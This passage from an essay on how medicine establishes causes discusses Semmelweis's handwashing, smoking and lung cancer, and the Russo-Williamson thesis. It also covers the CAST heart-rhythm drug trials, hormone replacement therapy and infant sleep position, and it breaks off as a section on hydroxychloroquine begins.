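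This mechanism explained several other observations. Women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital fell ill less often, and students had little reason to examine them when they arrived. Long labours were very dangerous in the doctors' clinic but not in the midwives' clinic. A woman in the doctors' clinic might undergo thirty internal examinations in three days.

In mid-May 1847, Semmelweis made everyone who entered the labour ward of the doctors' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. From June 1847 to February 1849, 122 of the clinic's 6,189 women died (2.0%). In 1848, the only full calendar year of washing, mortality was 1.3% in both clinics (45 of 3,556 women in the doctors' clinic and 43 of 3,219 in the midwives'). Mortality had also fallen in the midwives' clinic, so something else may have helped in both, but the gap between the two clinics, previously seven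 or eight percentage points, had closed. Stang and colleagues also checked whether transfers to other wards could have hidden deaths. For the doctors' clinic to have matched its 1846 mortality, the hospital would have had to transfer another 360 dying women out of it in 1848, eight times the clinic's recorded deaths. They consider this unrealistic.

Awkwardly for Semmelweis, mortality had already fallen to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before anyone used chlorine. He pointed out that another assistant, Breit, had held his post in those months, and that Breit and his students rarely attended autopsies. In April 1847, the first full month after Semmelweis returned, mortality was 18.3%. Defenders of bloodletting had also explained away unwelcome results afterwards. Semmelweis differed from them in that his explanation implied that cleaning the hands would lower mortality, and he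 then tried it.

### Why his colleagues rejected the explanation

Semmelweis was right that doctors' hands carried the disease, but wrong to think that it came only from corpses. His theory implied that one disinfection destroyed the poison for the whole visit, so students had to use chlorine when they entered the ward but only soap and water between patients (Sinclair, 1909, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*). That autumn, staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus, and almost all the women they examined soon afterwards caught the fever and died (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025, *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*). Semmelweis then widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients, and required chlorine between examinations as well.

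His friend Ferdinand von Hebra had by then published the early results, in late 1847. Mortality was 5.6% in the first five months of the year and 3.0% in the last seven. The first figure was probably too low. Lynøe and colleagues found that Semmelweis's table gives 912 births for February, where about 312 would fit both the other months and the percentage printed beside it. Correcting this raises the figure to 7.8%. Even the smaller difference would be hard to attribute to chance if each woman's risk was independent of the others'. But the fever came in waves, and in 1841 monthly mortality had ranged from under 1% to over 22%. Johann Klein, who ran the clinic, attributed the improvement to natural variation. This was a reasonable doubt with only seven months of figures. It was much less reasonable after 1848, but Semmelweis did not publish a full account of his own until 1861.

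Professor Levy of Copenhagen made a similar objection to the figures and also objected to the mechanism, arguing that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. That objection is sensible for a poison, whose effect depends on the dose, but not for bacteria, which multiply. Louis Pasteur did not grow the responsible bacterium from a patient's blood until about thirty years later. Semmelweis tried to support his theory in 1849 by putting infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed damage like that in the women. A second series gave ambiguous results, and the professor who ran it advised him to continue the trial in the clinic instead.

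Doctors also had less scientific reasons to reject the theory. Accepting it meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer, and Semmelweis attacked his critics harshly and personally. It is therefore hard to tell how much the lack of a germ theory contributed to the rejection. Lynøe and colleagues note that many doctors adopted chlorine washing while rejecting his account of why it worked. Some British doctors already used it because they believed the disease was contagious. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), a favourable journal notice, presented his results as proof that attendants carried the fever from patient to patient. In Vienna, his successors kept the rule but apparently enforced it half-heartedly, and mortality in the doctors' clinic reached 9.1% in 1854.

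Lynøe and colleagues suggest that doctors might have accepted Semmelweis's results if he had presented chlorine handwashing as a procedure that worked, without a theory to explain it. That may be true, but he probably would not have thought of using chlorine without a theory.

### Smoking and lung cancer

In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published studies showing that smokers developed lung cancer much more often than non-smokers. Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so confounding was a serious worry. For instance, an inherited trait might have made people both enjoy cigarettes and develop cancer.

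The size of the difference limits how far such a trait could explain it. Suppose that smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, which is roughly the size of the real difference, and that smoking itself is harmless. Let a fraction *s* of smokers and a smaller fraction *n* of non-smokers carry the trait, and let it multiply the risk by *R*. The ratio between the two groups' cancer rates is then

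(1 + *s*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *n*(*R* − 1)).

This ratio never exceeds *s*/*n*, however large *R* becomes. To explain a tenfold difference, the trait must therefore be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carry it, at least half of smokers must. A hidden trait linked this strongly to smoking is possible, but someone would have to find it. When a correlation is weak, a hidden trait is harder to rule out, because many ordinary differences between people could produce the correlation.

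In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause could explain both smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that smoking was the better explanation for the cancer. It suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. The argument continued for years, partly because the tobacco industry encouraged it.

Scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals and that some were likely to reach the lungs of regular smokers, and experiments had shown that certain chemicals cause tumours. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that this knowledge made a mechanism plausible, though unconfirmed, by 1976, when Doll and Richard Peto claimed to have established that smoking causes lung cancer. Semmelweis's colleagues had no comparable knowledge to make his particles believable.

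### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) defines both "correlated" and "established". A and B are correlated in this sense if knowing A changes the probability of B even after we take into account the possible confounders C, so that P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C). A claim is established when we can be confident both that it is true and that further evidence will not overturn it, so that we can use it as evidence for other claims.

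The word "normally" allows for unusual cases. If a patient would have died anyway from something else, the cause of her death may not have made her death more likely. If a doctor's failure to treat someone causes a blood clot, no physical process connects the missing treatment to the clot.

Russo and Williamson argue from history that doctors have waited for a mechanism before accepting a causal claim. In their account, doctors did not accept handwashing until the germ theory could explain it, or fully accept that smoking causes cancer until someone had established how. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers until they could show how.

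The theoretical argument for seeking evidence of a mechanism is that it helps to exclude other explanations for a correlation between A and B. B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Researchers may treat or measure the two groups differently, or look at so many outcomes that some correlation appears by chance. Two quantities may also rise over the same period for unrelated reasons. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances and exposures cause cancer, faced this problem with mobile phones. A large study had linked the heaviest use to certain cancers, and a Swedish study supported the link. But the evidence of a mechanism was weak, so, according to Williamson, the agency considered chance or bias more likely and did not treat the link as established.

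Russo and Williamson (2010), in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, also argue from what doctors use causal claims for. Doctors want to predict what a treatment will do, which requires a correlation that holds when they intervene. Umbrella use correlates with rain, for example, but banning umbrellas would not stop the rain. Doctors also want to explain illness, which requires a mechanism. Russo and Williamson cite in support the nine considerations that Bradford Hill listed in 1965 for judging whether a correlation is causal. Some, such as the strength of the correlation, concern whether the cause makes a difference to the outcome, while others, such as theoretical plausibility, concern mechanisms. But Hill wrote that none of the nine was indispensable, so his list supports looking for both kinds of evidence more clearly than it supports requiring both.

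### Objections and replies

Howick instead takes this history as a reason not to wait for a mechanism. If doctors had acted on Semmelweis's figures when they appeared, many mothers and babies would have lived, and earlier action against smoking would have prevented many deaths. In 2005, Gillies used the same cases to argue that demanding a mechanism is unwise when the outcome evidence is strong. Even if doctors did wait for a mechanism, that would not show they were right to wait.

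Howick adds that doctors have adopted other treatments besides aspirin without knowing how they worked. Scientists still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to suppress the tremor of Parkinson's disease, although researchers are not certain why this works.

Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that a suitable mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, so these examples do not count against it. Comparative studies can supply that evidence. If several large, well-run trials agree on a substantial effect, bias, chance and coincidental trends cannot explain it, and nothing else we know counts against a mechanism, then by elimination the treatment must affect the outcome somehow. Similarly, a patient who wakes after painless surgery can be sure that the anaesthetic acted on her body, even if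 no one can describe how. The philosopher Phyllis Illari made a related point: the thesis requires evidence of two things, but that evidence need not come from two kinds of study.

Howick suspects that this reasoning is circular. We can infer a mechanism from a trial only if we already assume that every real effect has one, so we have accepted the effect before we infer the mechanism. The inferred mechanism is therefore not an independent check on the effect. Williamson can answer that the assumption is reasonable and that known evidence against a mechanism could still block the inference. But his reply makes the thesis much less demanding in practice, because anyone with enough good trials can meet its requirement without studying a mechanism. Williamson thinks such cases are rare and that most causal claims also need other evidence of mechanisms.

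Gillies proposes a weaker thesis, which requires an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism. By "plausible" he means supported by general scientific knowledge, since a clever person can invent a story to fit almost any correlation. This thesis fits smoking well, but it would have given the wrong answer in Vienna, because a judgement of plausibility is only as reliable as the theories it is based on. In the 1840s, general medical knowledge favoured bad air and atmospheric influences, and Levy could appeal to it when he dismissed Semmelweis's particles.

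Doctors in Vienna also delayed because they confused establishing a claim with acting on it. Williamson accepts that a precaution with little downside can be worth taking before anyone has established that it works. If the trouble and sore hands from chlorine amounted to a hundredth of the benefit, the threshold for acting, H/(B + H), was only about 1%. Levy could have doubted the theory and washed his hands anyway. The case for acting on smoking was less clear-cut, because public campaigns cost money and a false alarm would have damaged trust in later health advice, but the outcome evidence was much stronger than was needed to justify a precaution.

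### When a trial gives an absurd result

Knowledge of mechanisms can also be a reason to doubt a trial. In July 2000, Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and randomly divided them into two groups. Someone then said a short prayer for the recovery of one group, years after its members had recovered or died. Mortality was similar in the two groups, but hospital stays and fevers had been significantly shorter in the prayed-for group (p = 0.01 and 0.04). Leibovici wrote that no known mechanism could account for this, but that the significant results and "flawless design" proved an effect. Williamson takes the paper as a joke with the serious purpose of making readers see that they should reject its conclusion.

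A statistically significant trial result can still leave an implausible effect very unlikely. Suppose the odds that prayer can change the past were one in a million before the trial. Suppose also that a real effect would produce a p-value of 0.01 or less 80% of the time, while chance alone would do so 1% of the time. Such a result makes the effect 80 times more likely, but the odds are still only about one in 12,500. Williamson dislikes this approach because the starting odds are subjective. He prefers to say that well-confirmed science rules out a mechanism, so we can't infer the effect from the trial, however good it is.

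Howick thinks one can reject Leibovici's result without appealing to mechanisms. It is unclear whether Leibovici chose hospital stay and fever as outcomes in advance, and anyone who measures many outcomes is likely to find a few differences by chance. The differences were also very small, and a slight, undetected bias could have produced them. A real effect should appear consistently in further unbiased trials. These are good reasons to doubt this trial, but a reader would have been right to doubt it before finding any of these faults, and would still be right if a repeat with its outcomes fixed in advance gave the same p-value. Howick accepts that mechanistic knowledge may count as part of the total evidence, so he and Williamson differ mainly over whether it is required.

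Levy reasoned about Semmelweis's results much as a modern reader does about the prayer trial. He was wrong because he relied on weak theories, whereas the modern reader relies on the strongly supported principle that causes come before their effects. Outcome evidence also kept accumulating in Vienna, where deaths fell when Breit's students stayed away from autopsies, rose when Semmelweis came back, fell again with the use of chlorine, and rose once more after he left.

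### Carrying a result to other people

Mechanisms can also help doctors judge whether a cause established in one group acts in others, which they usually want to know. Trials often exclude people who are very old, very ill or pregnant, and many studies of poisons use only animals. Williamson argues that to extend a result, we need evidence that the mechanism is similar in the new group and that no other mechanism there cancels its effect.

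Limonene, a compound found in citrus peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the cancer agency did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. The agency did classify benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, as a human carcinogen, even though it had no human studies that measured both exposure and cancer, because the animal evidence was excellent and the mechanism in humans was very similar.

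The agency has twice changed its judgement of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. By 1982, it considered it established that DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000 it lowered its rating of the danger to humans, because new research suggested that the liver tumours in rats and mice came from a process that did not matter in people. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found other pathways, some of which are relevant to humans. In 2000 it had wrongly assumed that the known pathway was the only one. A trial in humans would avoid this problem, but nobody can ethically run one to find out whether a chemical causes cancer.

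### Evidential pluralism

Williamson and others have since developed the thesis into a broader approach called evidential pluralism, which holds that reviewers should examine studies of mechanisms alongside comparative studies, without ranking either kind lower in advance. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026), which Williamson co-wrote, answers critics who fear that this would let weak evidence back into medicine. Howick, for example, has argued that the approach helps drug companies, which would like regulators to approve drugs on evidence that is easier to produce than a good trial. Other critics point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved in 2021 largely on mechanistic evidence and that its maker later abandoned.

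The paper replies that studies of mechanisms vary in quality, as other studies do, and that reviewers can check them for bias with similar tools. A laboratory experiment and a survey of patients are also unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar surveys. This argument is good when the studies are independent but weaker if one company pays for both the experiments and the trials, although the paper notes that mechanistic studies may depend less on industry funding. Evidential pluralism also requires more than a single favourable estimate to call a treatment effective, since reviewers must be confident that further research will not overturn the result.

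The paper returns for a working example to the cancer agency, which searches the literature and invites anyone to submit studies. Separate groups of experts grade the evidence from humans, from animals and on mechanisms by fixed criteria, and then all the experts meet to combine the grades into an overall classification. Critics have accused the agency of raising too many false alarms. Its defenders answer that it has not classified most of the exposures it has examined as even probable causes of cancer, but it could still be wrong about many of those it has. A better test would be to compare its past classifications with what later studies found, and with what reviewers would have concluded from the human studies alone.

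## Heart-rhythm drugs and hormone replacement: mechanisms that trials overturned

In the late twentieth century, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and gave women hormones after the menopause partly to prevent heart disease. In both cases, the mechanism and early observations of patients supported the treatment, but randomised trials then contradicted them. Evidential pluralists count on studies of mechanisms and comparisons of patients to expose each other's errors, but in these cases the mechanism and the early observations had not done so.

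### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

An electrical signal spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. After a heart attack, which cuts off the blood supply to part of the muscle, the lower chambers often contract too early and produce extra beats. The argument for suppressing these beats had three links:

1. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
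2. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide make the extra beats rarer.
3. The drugs therefore prevent sudden deaths.

Doctors had good evidence for the first two links. The third holds only if the extra beats help cause the deaths and the drugs do no comparable harm. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* (2011), early trials tested only whether the drugs suppressed abnormal rhythms. When researchers first reviewed these trials systematically in 1983, they found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, but doctors kept prescribing them.

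Cardiologists also had observations that seemed to support the third link. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, David Rind recalls that when he was a junior doctor in the 1980s, specialists at his hospital tried different drugs on patients with dangerous rhythms until one worked in the laboratory. Patients for whom they found such a drug survived much better than the rest. Rind asked how the specialists knew they were not just identifying people who would have lived longer anyway. A less damaged heart might respond better to drugs and be less likely to stop.

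### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the third link directly. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave every patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable monitor to check whether the extra beats became rarer. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that, by March 1989, they had in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue the drug or receive a placebo. Both groups therefore consisted of people whose hearts responded to treatment, which removed the problem that Rind had noticed.

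The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and five on placebo.

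On these figures, the drugs multiplied total mortality by 2.4 and deaths from abnormal rhythms by 2.6. The better-known ratios of 2.5 and 3.6 come from the preliminary report, which covered 730 patients on the drugs and 725 on placebo. The 3.6 also includes cardiac arrests that patients survived. In both sets of figures, the difference is far too large to attribute to chance.

The result surprised specialists. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, noted that the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal rhythm. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so even a doctor who monitored patients carefully for these milder problems would have had no warning of the harm.

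The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. They looked for patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems because these patients seemed to have more to gain (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes the results as similar to those for the other two drugs.

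### How the drugs may have killed

The investigators could not say why patients on the drugs died more often. The usual explanation since then involves re-entry, in which an electrical signal travels around a loop of heart muscle and repeatedly excites the same tissue. After each patch of muscle fires, it needs a short time to recover before it can fire again, so re-entry is possible only if the loop is longer than the distance the signal travels in that time.

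Suppose the signal travels at 50 centimetres a second and the muscle recovers in 0.3 seconds. The signal covers 15 centimetres in that time, so on a 10-centimetre loop it runs into muscle that has not recovered and dies out. Encainide and flecainide slow the signal by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. If a drug halves the speed, the signal covers only 7.5 centimetres while the muscle recovers, so it can keep circling. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which has the opposite effect, but in this example it would have to lengthen it by at least a third to stop the circling.

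The slowing is probably worst in muscle that is short of blood. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this that includes later analyses of CAST, in which patients on the drugs were at particular risk if they had had a type of heart attack that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and Lane and Tinker mention other possible contributors, such as high levels of the drug in the body.

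If slowing the signal is dangerous, one alternative is to lengthen the recovery time without slowing it. The drug d-sotalol does this by blocking a potassium channel. In the SWORD trial, researchers gave it to heart-attack survivors whose hearts pumped weakly, and stopped early because 5.0% of those on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Correcting one suspected fault in the mechanism had not made the next prediction reliable. The cause of the deaths is again uncertain, but Lane and Tinker point out that the trial allowed doses that lengthened recovery enough to risk a different dangerous rhythm.

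Japanese cardiology guidelines of 2004 and 2009 recommended the Sicilian Gambit, in which the doctor identifies the mechanism of an abnormal rhythm and selects a drug that acts on its weak point. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* (Ono, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2022) kept the approach but warned that it does not always lead to appropriate treatment. It also prioritized prolonging and improving patients' lives over stopping the abnormal rhythm.

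### Surrogate outcomes

The number of extra beats was a surrogate outcome. Researchers use surrogates because they give faster answers. A monitor can count extra beats within a day, whereas recording the 89 deaths in CAST took almost 1,500 patients and ten months.

A surrogate can predict an outcome and still be a poor guide to treatment. A drug's effect on deaths is the sum of its effect through the surrogate and its effect by all other routes, and measuring the surrogate gives information only about the first. Suppose that suppressing extra beats saved one patient in a hundred. Since deaths in CAST rose by almost five in a hundred, the drugs must have killed nearly six in a hundred by other routes. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed mortality, so the additional deaths must still have come from the drugs' other effects.

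A smaller trial had pointed to this danger years earlier. In 1980, researchers gave 48 people with suspected heart attacks a related drug, lorcainide, and 47 a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with one on placebo. Among the surviving patients whom the researchers could assess at six weeks, two of the 24 on lorcainide (8%) had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo (38%). The drug looked very effective by the measure it was meant to improve, but the comparison had the same flaw as Louis's recovery times because it left out the patients who had died.

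The researchers concluded that lorcainide worked against abnormal rhythms and said they had not designed the study to measure survival. They did not publish the study until 1993, as McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010) note in *Reporting bias in medical research*. With only ten deaths, it could not have settled the question of survival, but publishing it earlier would have given doctors a reason to count deaths in other trials.

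### The comparison with Vietnam

Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action during the whole Vietnam War. He cites the 2006 edition of *Testing Treatments*, a book on medical research for general readers, and the 2011 edition makes the same claim about Americans. The estimate probably comes from *Deadly Medicine* (1995), by the journalist Thomas Moore, but Moore's figure seems to have been lower. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) tested his allegations, and a summary of the paper quotes him as writing that more than 50,000 people died in two years. A review of his book, reproduced on the Social Audit website, also compares the total with American losses in Vietnam and does not describe it as a yearly toll.

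More than 40,000 Americans died in action in Vietnam. At the time of the CAST announcement, manufacturers estimated that over 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide. If all of them had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, about 5.8% a year, the drugs would have killed roughly 12,000 people a year. Many users were probably at lower risk. Moore also counted other rhythm drugs, so his total could be higher, but CAST doesn't support a figure above 40,000 a year.

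Anderson and colleagues looked for the deaths in national statistics. Coronary deaths in the United States fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and 103 in 1990, after sales had collapsed. They calculated that an additional 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have visibly changed this trend, and they found no such change. This is good evidence against a large surge in deaths. It is weaker evidence against a high but steady number of deaths, because total sales of this broad class of drugs did not rise when encainide and flecainide arrived. If the new drugs replaced older ones that were just as dangerous, the deaths they caused would not have changed the trend. CAST showed that the drugs killed patients like those it studied, but nobody has established how many people they killed nationally.

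### Patients unlike those in the trial

Some cardiologists now argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. After CAST, guidelines advised against it for almost anyone with structural heart disease, a broad term that includes thickened heart muscle, inherited muscle diseases and narrowed arteries. They extended the advice to propafenone, a related drug that CAST had not tested. In *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) say no relevant data supported extending the result in these ways.

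The patients in CAST were unusual by current standards. According to Karakasis and colleagues, nearly four in five enrolled within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about one in five had a heart that pumped normally. More than a third had not had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed. If the drugs killed patients by slowing electrical signals in heart muscle that was short of blood, patients with stable disease and a good blood supply should be at lower risk.

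Recent observational studies partly support this. In one, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease who took flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on another class of rhythm drugs. In another, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on flecainide or propafenone than on sotalol. Doctors have avoided giving flecainide to sicker patients since 1989, so those who receive it may be healthier in ways the researchers did not measure.

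Tsiachris and colleagues consider flecainide safe for carefully selected patients, while Karakasis and colleagues say the evidence is not yet strong enough to change practice. Both groups want randomised trials, and one trial is already comparing flecainide with another drug for restoring a normal rhythm in people with treated coronary disease. The more cautious position is better supported, because the argument that flecainide is safe for these patients combines a mechanism with observational data, as the original argument for the drugs did. However, CAST does not show that flecainide harms these patients.

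### Hormones and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy supplies oestrogen, sometimes with a second hormone, to women whose own production has fallen since the menopause. The explanation for its supposed benefit to the heart was more detailed than the one for rhythm drugs. In the version Howick describes, oestrogen binds to receptors on various cells, lowers fats in the blood, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely. These effects should lead to fewer heart attacks and strokes.

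Comparisons of patients were consistent with the proposed mechanism. Petitti, Perlman and Sidney (1987) compared ten or more years of records from 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not. Women on oestrogen had lower mortality from every cause except cancer. Other studies had similar results, and doctors prescribed hormones widely.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then tested the treatment in a randomised trial. Its first results, in 2002, showed more coronary heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women who took oestrogen combined with progestin, a synthetic version of progesterone. Rind thinks this trial and an earlier one, HERS, are a more important lesson about evidence than CAST, because they showed that the observational data suggesting a benefit for the heart were wrong.

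In the older studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones cannot plausibly protect anyone from murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, perhaps in income or where they lived. Researchers could easily adjust for some differences, such as smoking, but not for others.

Defenders of the earlier evidence responded with the timing hypothesis, that hormones protect the heart only in women aged 50 to 59. A larger proportion of the women in the trial were over 60, so on this view the results of the observational studies and the trial could both be correct, but for different women. The drugs also differed, since the 1987 study concerned oestrogen and the 2002 trial used the combination.

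Howick wrote in 2011 that many people doubted the timing hypothesis, but that even if it is true, the trial showed that the treatment is likely to harm women over 60. Whether starting earlier protects the heart is still disputed, and it is hard to settle because few women in their fifties have heart attacks. If 1% of them would otherwise have one during a trial and hormones prevented a quarter of these, researchers would need about 22,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could measure the state of the arteries instead, but that is a surrogate for heart attacks.

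### When two kinds of evidence are wrong together

Under the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires both a mechanism and a correlation to establish a causal claim, the case for hormone replacement would have seemed strong before 2002. Defenders of the thesis can fairly reply that neither was established, because the studies were open to confounding and nobody had ruled out pathways that might cancel the benefit. But this means that having both kinds of evidence is not enough when each is weak.

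Suppose researchers examine 100 useless treatments, and mechanistic reasoning and observational studies each wrongly favour 20 of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, about four treatments will pass both tests, but if the errors always occur together, 20 will pass. Even when the errors are independent, some useless treatments get through, and doctors are especially likely to adopt them because the two kinds of evidence seem to agree.

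The errors are less likely to be independent when researchers develop an explanation for a benefit they already believe in. The mechanism Howick describes was set out in *The Protective Effects of Estrogen on the Cardiovascular System*, which Mendelsohn and Karas published in 1999, more than a decade after Petitti and her colleagues had reported lower mortality. Much of the underlying biology may have been sound, but researchers trying to explain why a treatment protects the heart have less reason to look for ways it could do damage.

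## Advice given before trials: infant sleep, hydroxychloroquine and face masks

People ask for less evidence when a measure costs almost nothing, or when patients are dying and doctors have nothing else to offer. But such a measure may do harm that nobody has thought of. Laying babies on their fronts to sleep was free, while hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients and face masks against infection were both cheap and urgent.

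### Why parents laid babies on their fronts

In the 1940s, pathologists began to examine more of the babies who died suddenly in their sleep. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traces the advice that followed. In 1944, a New York pathologist named Abramson noted that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down, although babies then did not usually sleep that way. Health officials began a campaign against the position. A year later, the paediatrician Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the oxygen in the air they breathed. The oxygen level fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. He rejected the suffocation theory, which he also criticised for making parents feel guilty, and the campaign soon ended. Woolley had evidence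 against one mechanism, but he had not explained why so many of the dead babies lay face down.

Doctors then proposed other causes, including inhaled vomit. Benjamin Spock, the American author of the best-selling *Baby and Child Care*, recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. In 1958 he explained that a baby on his back is more likely to choke if he vomits, and that he tends to keep his head turned to the same side, which may flatten it. Other writers repeated these arguments, and some claimed that front sleeping also reduced wind or made breathing easier. Gilbert and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. A substantial proportion of those published from 1954 to 1988 favoured front sleeping. A few writers disagreed, including one who in 1966 called front sleeping an American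 fashion and warned of suffocation.

The argument about vomit was easy to follow, but nobody had tested it. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit, and *Maternal knowledge and practice of safe infant sleep position in South Ethiopia* reports no increased risk of choking on a flat surface, even in babies with reflux. Babies on their fronts sleep longer, probably because the position makes them harder to rouse and weakens the body's control of breathing and circulation. This pathway doesn't involve vomit, so someone who checked only Spock's reasoning would not have found it. Spock may have been right that sleeping on the back affects the shape of the head. In Finland, flattened skulls became more common as back sleeping spread, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*.

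### The evidence on cot death

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. Because it is rare, researchers usually compare babies who have died with living babies from the same area. They divide the odds that a dead baby slept on its front rather than its back by the same odds for living babies. For a rare event, this odds ratio is close to the risk of SIDS for babies who sleep on their fronts divided by the risk for those who sleep on their backs.

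Gilbert and colleagues found 40 suitable studies, none of them a randomised trial. The two earliest, published in 1965 and 1970, together give an odds ratio of 2.93, so front sleeping appeared to almost triple the risk. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 7.47, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase to a sevenfold one. In the 1965 study, coroners recorded how dead babies were found, while health visitors recorded how living babies usually slept. These positions can differ because babies can roll over. Since the only argument for the advice was an untested claim about vomit, this evidence was a good reason to withdraw it, though not proof that front sleeping was harmful.

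Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no further study of sleeping position was published until 1986, although several teams had collected data. By then, five studies combined gave an odds ratio of 3.00 for sleeping on the front compared with any other position, with a narrower interval of 1.69 to 5.31.

The advice also helped to hide the harm it caused. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons, so while books recommended front sleeping, many of the babies who slept that way came from lower-risk families. Suppose that front sleeping multiplies every baby's risk by 4.5, that half of families have four times the risk of the other half for unrelated reasons, and that 80% of low-risk families follow the current advice but only 50% of high-risk families do. Researchers would then find that front sleeping multiplies the risk by about 3.1 while the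 advice favours it, and by about 6.6 after the advice is reversed. The pooled odds ratios from real studies were 2.95 before the change and 6.91 after it. Gilbert and colleagues favour this explanation for the increase, but they note that parents of babies who died may also have reported the sleeping position differently once they knew front sleeping was dangerous.

When countries began advising parents, around 1990, not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, SIDS fell by 50 to 70%. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice had killed about 11,000 babies in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the first figure crude. It attributes the whole fall to sleeping position, by treating the rate in the year after Britain's campaign as the rate there would always have been without the old advice.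 But deaths fell quickly in many countries as front sleeping became less common, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits.

The British estimate amounts to nearly 12 deaths a week, or roughly one baby in a thousand. A family doctor who saw a few dozen births a year could have given the advice throughout a career without noticing the harm.

### Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19

Hydroxychloroquine is a cheap drug that doctors have long used to treat malaria and rheumatic diseases. Early in 2020, researchers found that it and its close relative chloroquine could stop the new coronavirus from infecting kidney cells from African green monkeys. Both drugs reduce the acidity of endosomes, small compartments through which a virus can enter a cell. Using an existing drug for a new disease, known as repurposing, saves time because researchers already know much about the drug's safety.

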